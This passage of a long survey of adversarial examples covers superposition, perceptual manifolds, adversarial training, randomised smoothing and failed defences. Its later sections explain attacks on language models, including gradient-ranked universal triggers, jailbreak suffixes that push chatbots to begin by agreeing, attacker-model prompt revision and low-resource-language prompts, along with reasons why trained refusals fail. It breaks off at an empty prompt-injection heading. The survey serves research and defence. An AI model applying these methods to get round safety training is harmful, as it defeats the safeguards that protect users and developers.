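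Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a realistic network is less direct. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the image network ResNet18 that had received different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate the first one's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. The approximation was more accurate for the more robust versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition, though a network that had discarded fine detail might also be easier to approximate. In the last stage they measured, PGD examples raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack worked by activating many features slightly. They could not change the superposition in ResNet18 to test whether its robustness would also change.

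Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to isolating the cause. In their artificial task, every input number counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The right answer after any change can therefore be calculated by addition, without human judgment. The network has to pass the evidence through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes, such as two dimensions for seven classes, so the classes' representations overlap. The researchers used these overlaps to calculate the most damaging change, and PGD found nearly the same one. The cosine similarity between the two changes was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction.

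Whether an attack transferred between separately trained networks also depended on the overlaps. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. With independent inputs, the arrangements differed and only 5% transferred. When the researchers widened the bottleneck until every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

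That network was as linear as the others, so linearity wasn't enough to make it fragile. But the task has no non-robust features, because every input is genuine evidence by definition. Superposition can evidently produce adversarial examples without them, though both may still be present with photographs. On CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues measured the correlation between how attacks moved the scores of uninvolved classes and how the class directions overlapped in the final layer. The correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, one for each class. When there is room for every class, something other than overlap in the final layer apparently shapes most of an attack. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The linear classifier of 3s and 7s also shows that it isn't necessary, since that classifier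 has no hidden layer where superposition could occur and still fails on nearly every altered digit.

Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. They suggest that a perturbation towards "ship" activates an interfering mixture of the internal patterns that the first network uses to recognise ships. The mixture looks like noise to a person, but it contains enough information about ships for a second network to learn from. If so, the 63% score is as consistent with superposition as with non-robust features.

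### Evidence from single neurons

Much of the case for superposition rested on neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimates that about 90% of the cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He also rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, the image network in which researchers first described it. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied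 what neurons in language models add to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Separate neurons are directions at right angles, so concepts that each have their own neuron are less likely to interfere with each other, which weakens the case for the superposition hypothesis. But both findings describe behaviour on ordinary inputs, where the hypothesis also predicts little interference. Under the hypothesis, an attack succeeds by combining many weak activations that ordinary inputs never combine.

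Overlap could also occur outside the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects to find it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. This list has far fewer entries than the model has neurons, so even neurons with one job each may have to write to it in overlapping directions.

Removing a network's weak activations would be a more informative test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weaker activations in one language model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the active parts of the network raised the loss by just 2.9%. The weak activations therefore hardly matter on ordinary text. If adversarial inputs stopped working without them, that would be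 strong evidence for interference.

### The size of a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation that depends on the trained network instead of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all pictures that it assigns to c with high confidence:

PM(c) = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of values in a picture, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. This set is sampled with the search from random noise described earlier, and the samples are then used to estimate the number of dimensions in which they vary.

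Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. It takes the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions and computes (Σλ)² / Σλ². Two equal variances give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction. A second measure compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, which become more similar as the dimension grows. This second measure underestimates high dimensions unless there are enormous numbers of samples, so its large values are lower limits.

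For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was even wider for large pictures, where an ordinary ImageNet network's manifolds had over 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, the model that matches pictures to captions, had more than 135,000, and a meaningless caption gave the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". The researchers call this mismatch exponential misalignment because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

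Their argument is that a set which extends in nearly every direction must come close to every picture. They illustrate it with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions, with its centre at a random place in the cube. The expected squared distance to it from a random picture is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, the squared difference between the picture and the centre averages 1/6 per direction. In the other d directions, the picture is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius R counts toward the distance to the ellipsoid. R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii, which the researchers draw uniformly between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3.

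With d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6 ≈ 509, and the second is zero because √(20/6) ≈ 1.8 is well inside the radius. The ellipsoid is almost as far away as a second random picture would be, at D/6 = 512. With d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)² ≈ 11. Salvatore and colleagues give about 50 for this case. The formula gives less because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere; solving for the nearest point on the actual ellipsoid gives about 52.

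The squared distance falls by a factor of about ten as the dimension rises, but the remaining distance is still larger than real attacks can cover. A squared distance of 52 means a distance of 7.2, while a budget of 8/255 allows a change of length at most 1.7. The toy model supports the claim that the distance shrinks with dimension, but evidence that real manifolds come close enough has to come from trained networks.

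The researchers measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, and noise was farther from those manifolds. The squared distance the search had to cover was near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances were slightly smaller when the search started from photographs instead of noise, but they followed the same pattern. Robust ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

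Even in the most robust networks, the manifolds had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for the photographs. The ratio varied by class. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifolds for horse, dog and deer had ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and samples from them looked recognisably like those animals. Samples from manifolds of much higher dimension looked like noise.

### Whether dimension is the cause

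None of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional manifolds. This makes the correlation more impressive as a prediction, but it also means nobody tested whether changing the dimension would change robustness.

The way the samples are made could produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a small change is enough to make a fragile network classify noise as a cat, the finished samples are still mostly noise, and their participation ratio will be close to 3,072 whatever the rest of the manifold looks like. In a robust network, the search has to travel much farther and changes the samples more. The measured dimension would then partly measure how easily the network is fooled. It also isn't a dimension in the strict mathematical sense. A network's probabilities change continuously, so a picture above the 0.9 threshold stays above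 it after a small enough change in any direction. Every non-empty perceptual manifold therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, even in robust networks. The participation ratio differs between networks because it measures how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions.

Adversarial training could also be a common cause. The best networks on RobustBench build on it, and it moves boundaries away from photographs, flattens them and seems to reduce superposition. A correlation across such networks can't show which of these changes makes them robust. One network in the comparison also fits the theory rather poorly, with 43% robust accuracy but manifolds whose participation ratios range from 1,397 to 3,016. Evidently, a network can become much more robust while some of its manifolds still extend in nearly every direction.

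### Which explanations conflict

Most of these explanations can be true together. A network may learn non-robust features, store them in overlapping directions and respond to them almost linearly over short distances. Its decision boundaries will then run close to every photograph, and its perceptual manifolds will be large. But the explanations imply different remedies. If the cause is non-robust features in the data, a network that stores its features in separate directions will still be fragile, because it will still rely on the non-robust ones. If the cause is superposition, the same network should be robust without training on adversarial inputs.

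The decisive experiment would train networks on the same photographs, to the same accuracy, and vary only how much their features overlap. Nobody knows how to do this yet in a realistic network, because a bottleneck like the one Stevinson and colleagues used controls only the final layer. A smaller experiment is already possible in their artificial task, where non-robust features don't exist. Researchers could craft adversarial inputs against a network with a bottleneck, relabel them as Ilyas and colleagues did, and train a fresh network on them. If the fresh network learned the correct rule, the success of the original relabelling experiment would no longer favour non-robust features over superposition.

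Testing whether the dimension of perceptual manifolds makes networks vulnerable requires a different experiment, with a training method that penalises the measured dimension and uses no adversarial examples. If robust accuracy then rose and held up under adaptive attacks, the case that dimension is a cause would be much stronger. If the dimension fell but the network remained as easy to fool, the correlation between dimension and vulnerability would be a by-product of adversarial training.

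## Defending image classifiers and testing the defences

The most robust image classifiers come from adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by the attacks described above. This training is slow and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, and the best CIFAR-10 network on the main leaderboard still gets about a quarter of the test pictures wrong under attack. Researchers have therefore kept looking for better defences, but most of those they found stopped working once someone designed an attack for them.

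### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training replaces each picture's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over training pictures and their labels, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one input value. The attack searches for the inner maximum, while training minimizes the outer expression. Mądry and colleagues point out that a low enough value of the whole expression would guarantee a low loss under every allowed perturbation, since even the worst one would leave the loss low. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so in practice it doesn't provide this guarantee.

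On CIFAR-10, one step of their training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of 2/255 on each picture, projecting back into the budget after every step.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the altered pictures, with their original labels.
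4. Move the weights a small step downhill and discard the altered pictures.

The network has changed by the next time a picture is used, so the attack has to start again. The third step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because it shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation can be used to lower the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, since networks with ReLU aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

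Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps, now a common choice, a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Attacking with a single step is faster, but when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large perturbation budget, the network learned to handle the narrow range of pictures that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Researchers now call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. It is easy to miss because ordinary accuracy stays high while robust accuracy drops to near zero, as *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) describes. A fast method presented in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still collapsed in about half its runs until the researchers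 added a safeguard. With the safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and they reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a small network. A multi-step method did better but took several times as much computation.

Robustness also requires a larger network. Small networks that could learn a task through ordinary training sometimes learned nothing when trained on adversarial images, and gave every image the same label.

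### What it costs and where it stops

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 design classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Papers on defences seldom report the accuracy after ordinary training, so readers can't see how much accuracy the defence loses. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary network of exactly the same design had a published score, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point.

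The usual explanation for the accuracy lost in adversarial training is that the network has to give up useful non-robust features. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, try to keep some of them. They mark the parts of each training image that matter for recognising the object and restrict the training attack to the rest. They report higher accuracy on unattacked images with robustness maintained under AutoAttack, and the largest gains against small perturbation budgets. This makes sense because fine detail on the object is still reliable when an attacker can hardly alter it.

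The protection is also specific to the attack in the formula. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit network at a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply just beyond that. Changing how size is measured can matter as much. Changing one colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture from 0 to 1 far exceeds a budget of 8/255, but this change has length 1 as a vector, while a change within the budget can have length 1.74. Training on changes within the budget does not train the network to resist the larger change to a single value. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard under several measures of size and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between measures.

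### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training leaves open whether a better attack would succeed, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within some limit can change the classifier's answer. In 2019, randomised smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on images the size of ImageNet's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible bound for this method with Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

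The method wraps an existing classifier f in a new one, g. To classify a picture x, it adds random noise many times over, asks f about each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Each value of the noise η is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose that f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same answer for every picture closer to x than

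R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where distance is the length of the change as a vector, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With noise of σ = 0.5, a top class at 90% and the rest at 10%, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof assumes nothing about f, which is why it works for networks of any size. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the two clouds overlap heavily when δ is short compared with the noise. The only question is how much of the top class's 90% could lie in the part of the cloud that is left behind. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible f is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the top class keeps a probability of

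Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a change of length 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 can lower it to 50%, where g may change its prediction. Because this worst case exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on a graphics card of the time. Sampling also limits the provable radius to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example, even if all 100,000 copies agree. A prediction without a certificate needs perhaps 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but the program declines to answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. An attacker can make the program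 decline more often by altering pictures to bring the vote closer to a tie.

On ImageNet, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67% both correctly classified and certified 49% of the test pictures at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, the certified share was 12% and the ordinary accuracy 44%, because larger radii need stronger noise, which hides the object.

These radii are small. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by just under 3/255, so the certificate in the example doesn't cover the usual budget of 8/255. The same change spread over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture moves each by less than half of one brightness level. Shifting or rotating the picture, or covering part of it with a sticker, generally produces a change far longer than R, so the proof gives no protection. The proof also guarantees only that the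 answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong, as when g labels a dog a ship.

### Why so many defences failed

Besides these two methods, the literature contains many defences with high measured robustness but no proof. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of them, all accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven scored well because their design caused gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of this masking and described an attack for each.

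Some defences process the picture with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding its values. The attacker runs the real operation when classifying the picture, but computes the gradient as if the operation did nothing, which is nearly true because a preprocessor has to leave the picture looking much the same. Other defences randomly change the picture or the network, which makes each gradient noisy, so the attacker averages over many draws. A few pass the picture through a long loop of computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker then skips the loop and searches only among pictures that it would leave unchanged.

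Five of the seven defences ended with accuracies of 5% or less, a sixth with 9% and the last with 55%. In the same tests, Mądry and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 47%, close to the 46% they had originally reported.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of gradient masking, such as one-step attacks beating many-step attacks, or random search succeeding where gradient-based attacks fail. Another is robust accuracy that stays above zero however large the attacker's budget. An attacker who may change every value by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so if a classifier still appears robust, the attack has failed to find adversarial images that exist. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reported this last sign in networks that read marks on ballot papers, where one attack with an unlimited budget left 16% of the answers correct. The researchers concluded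 that the gradients were masked and built a better attack.

Researchers who proposed new defences soon began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that their gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence can show none of the signs and still depend on masking, particularly if it adds random noise to the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might miss some cases.

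Adaptive testing requires anyone who proposes a defence to assume that the attacker knows its full design and weights, but not the random numbers it will draw, and then to build the strongest attack they can against that defence. No number of failed attacks proves that a defence works, because a single successful one would refute it.

The rule can be awkward to apply to input purification, which cleans a picture before it is classified, for example by compressing it or removing noise. A purifier doesn't detect which pictures an attacker has altered, so it distorts them all, which lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Many purifiers are also random, so attacks on them need to average over repeated runs. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) therefore tests purifiers with an averaging version of PGD. It tests adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, because a network trained on PGD examples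 appears more robust than it is when PGD is also the test. This comparison is as fair as any so far, but the scores still come from two different attacks.

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, avoid losing accuracy on ordinary pictures by acting only after a separate detector has flagged an input. They then attack the flagged picture again until its label changes. An adversarial example usually lies just across a boundary between labels, so the nearest other label tends to be the original one. Recovering that label matters because rejecting an altered stop sign isn't enough to make a self-driving car stop. The method works less well when the attack has pushed the picture far past the boundary, which an attacker who knows about the defence can do deliberately.

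### The dispute over multi-resolution self-ensembles

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that seemed to be an exception to this history. It was inspired by the small, constant eye movements that keep shifting the image on the retina. The network receives four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, each with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour.

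They also noticed that when an attack changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car, the middle layers often still predict dog. So they take predictions from many layers and combine them with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all of that class's scores. It then ranks the classes by a middling score, such as the median, instead of the average. An attacker who completely controls one layer's scores therefore gains little.

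Without adversarial training, the network scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding some adversarial training raised these scores to 78% and 51%, above every other network then on the leaderboard. Attacks on the network also changed images in ways that people could recognise, such as adding cat-like shapes when the target was "cat", and many took this as a sign that the gradients were sound.

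That November, four researchers reported an attack that reduced the accuracy to nearly zero. Fort couldn't reproduce the result and found a bug in their code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and in each round the code measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. Fort (2025) documents in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the total change could reach 160/255. The four researchers acknowledged the mistake within days.

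The corrected attack still causes most of the loss in accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) combines this attack with the work of a second team that had tested the defence independently. The table gives the percentage of correct answers as the attack improved, with changes to the image always kept within 8/255.

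| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Crafted against a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws as well | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Most of the apparent robustness came from CrossMax and the random noise, which made the loss too jagged for gradient-based attacks to work well. None of the techniques in the table was new in 2024. The figures come from only 100 test images, but their uncertainty of two to four points is small compared with a fall of 50 points.

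Fort's reply also claims that a stronger version of the defence, which combines all 54 layers of the network, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. This measurement was preliminary, and the figure is less than half of what the best adversarially trained network achieves. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the versions with adversarial training because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released them.

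The other claim is that some of these attacks succeed because they change what the picture shows. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes to choose from. Like the network, most people classified the altered house as a road and the altered sea as a mountain. Two pictures and a restricted choice are weak evidence, but the human check in the 2024 scaling study found the same effect in several hundred pictures. So it is wrong to assume that a change of 8/255 never alters what people see. The effect would vindicate this particular defence only if it accounted for a large share of the successful attacks, and nobody has counted how many it explains. Zhang and colleagues print a sample in which some of the changes look like the new class and others like noise.

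Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images to disk and using a separate program to check that the changes stay within the allowed budget, so that a bug in the attack code doesn't also affect the check.

### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks partly to discourage defences tuned to AutoAttack. When Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026, its newest entries dated from 2024, and stronger networks may exist that nobody has submitted. The top entries for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet all used MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the internal activity of a network that has already been through adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 leader classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack. The figures were 75.13% and 44.78% on CIFAR-100, and 78.80% and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255.

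*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures, again at a budget of 4/255, for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers used in its study of human vision.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
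| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

These scores come from a sample of 1,000 pictures and are uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so Swin-L's 62.3% is no evidence that it beats the leaderboard's 62.12%. The two largest networks score well above the others, but the gap can't be attributed to size alone, because ResNet-101 also had a shorter and simpler training run.

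How far could size go? *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tried to forecast this in 2024. Its researchers adversarially trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million computer-generated CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted the loss under attack to a formula:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. The researchers let B and E depend on how realistic the generated pictures were. The formula implied that the previous record-holder was too large for its training data. A practical test supported this, as a network less than a third of the size, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one point.

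Extended much further, the formula levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. The researchers estimate that humans perform at about the same level, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations of training to reach it. Their best network, which reached 73.71%, took a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion from experiments with one family of networks and one set of small pictures. The human figure is also rough, because it assumes that people would correctly classify every attacked picture that the network classified correctly.

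The later results fit the forecast so far. The current leader scores only 1.57 points higher than the scaling study's best model and uses the same network design, with MeanSparse applied after training, so the gain didn't come from scale. The leaderboard has also had no new entry for two years, as one would expect if progress now required a great deal of compute, but researchers may equally have moved on to language models.

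## Crafted text against language models

An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker, but can change text only by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens, so they can't simply follow the gradient as PGD does. Attacks on text also have no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, because researchers have no agreed measure of how much a change alters the meaning.

### Using gradients to rank tokens

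PGD works on pictures because each small step leads to another valid picture, whose loss is close to what the gradient predicted. Text doesn't allow such small steps because there is no valid text between two tokens. The number of candidates isn't the obstacle, since twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ sequences, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁷² (about 10⁹²⁵) candidates for a small colour picture.

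Inside the network, though, text does become continuous. The first layer replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used this gradient to rank possible replacements. If the current token has embedding e and a candidate has embedding e′, the predicted change in the loss is

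(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL

L is now the loss for the answer the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to lower it. Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers, the current token is at (1, 1), and the slopes of L there are (0.4, −0.2). Switching to a token at (0, 2) should change the loss by −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, while switching to one at (2, 1) should raise it by 0.4. The attacker repeats this calculation for every token in the vocabulary to rank the candidates. This took less computation than running any of the tested networks once.

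FGSM relies on the same linear approximation, which is less accurate here because replacing a token is a large change. The search therefore runs the network on the top-ranked candidates to check which ones actually lower the loss.

Wallace and colleagues averaged the loss over many inputs to find universal triggers, short sequences that change a model's answer on most inputs they are added to. Nobody had planted these triggers in the training data. Three words placed before each positive film review reduced a network's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though the search excluded words of praise or blame. Ten words reduced it to 13%.

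Another test used networks that decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single negative word before the second sentence cut accuracy from about 90% to below 1% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. One network then labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. Contradictory pairs were much harder to attack, and the best triggers lowered accuracy on them by only 8 to 19 points on average. The networks had probably learned to treat negative words as evidence of contradiction because such words were more common in the contradictions used for training. A network not used in the search for triggers was just as vulnerable, as expected if it had learned the same shortcut. Some of these errors are debatable, since an added negative word can also change how a person reads the sentence.

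In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used a related search against chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, looking for a suffix that made the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A chatbot continues from its own first words, so a reply that begins by agreeing is more likely to comply. The suffixes may have some meaning to the model. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and reports that later research found some suffixes systematically activate particular response formats.

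Other attacks need only the target's outputs, not its gradients. A second language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply, much as Graham-Cumming's second filter learned from the spam that got through. The resulting prompts are usually readable.

### Irrelevant sentences in maths problems

The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase may replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. Maths problems make it easier to identify real failures, because the right answer is known and people can check whether an altered problem still has the same answer.

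Rajeev and colleagues found that even this check excludes many apparent successes. Their target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Attacking R1 directly would have been slow and expensive, so they looked for attacks using the cheaper DeepSeek V3. A language model rewrote 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, up to 20 times each, and V3 then got at least one version wrong for 574 of them. R1 also failed on 114 of these. People then compared altered problems with the originals. Only about 60% still asked the same question, and R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly, so roughly half of the apparent successes were real errors.

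The researchers extracted three sentences that could follow any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about cats and a question suggesting a possible answer. They tested these on 225 new problems. With the sentences added, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, and the rate for a smaller model trained on R1's answers rose from about 2.8% to 8%.

But the higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to an error. If R1 randomly made errors on 1.5% of attempts, three attempts with harmless sentences would produce at least one error on 1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4% of problems. So the apparent tripling could come largely from giving the model three chances to fail. Individually, the sentences multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If these figures follow the paper's order for the sentences, the fact about cats made no difference to R1's error rate, although according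 to the paper's summary it more than doubles errors. An error rate of 1.5% also means errors on only three or four of the 225 problems.

Distractors that seem to belong in a problem do far more damage. *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant information to word problems in Bengali. Quantities belonging to another person or thing in the story were the most disruptive. Qwen 2.5, a small model with 3 billion weights, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, and used about 5.2 times as many tokens as standard models. One plausible explanation is that school problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so models learn to use every number they find.

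How a model fails seems to depend on its ability. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an altered problem, with extra details and arithmetic conditions, that no tested model solved. The smallest models lost track of the order of the steps, a mid-sized one relied on the irrelevant details, and a more advanced one added complications that weren't in the problem.

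Other tests change the problem itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the numbers in familiar problems clearly lowered reasoning models' scores, perhaps because the models had memorised the originals. The right answer changes too, so these are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. All of these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

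### Why trained refusals fail

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a model trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes complies, as *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) recounts. One is that developers train the model to be both helpful and safe, and these objectives compete. A prompt that appeals strongly to helpfulness, for example by presenting a request as research or education, can outweigh the tendency to refuse. Many people who say they are doing research are telling the truth, but a toxicology student and a poisoner may send the same words. If a developer makes the model more suspicious of such requests, it becomes less helpful to the student.

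The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to understand language from an enormous variety of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand a request in an unusual form without recognising that it should refuse. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that prompts in languages uncommon in the training data sometimes get past a model's safeguards.

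*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) provides experimental evidence that safe behaviour can be harder to generalise than unsafe behaviour. In its experiments, a network learned to imitate a teacher network that behaved either safely or unsafely. In a simulation of a small drone, imitators of both kinds of teacher had the same average error of 0.1 on their training tasks. With language models that handled customer records, the training errors were 1.38 for the safe teacher and 1.00 for the unsafe one, a small difference given how much the results varied. On new tasks, however, imitating the safe teacher was considerably harder. A low training error is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave safely elsewhere. These experiments tested actions rather than refusals in conversation, so they support the general claim about safe behaviour more strongly than its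 application to refusals.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. More varied safety examples should help with mismatched generalisation without making a model refuse honest requests more often, but they can't fully resolve a conflict between objectives, because some requests are harmful or harmless depending on who sends them.

### Prompt injection

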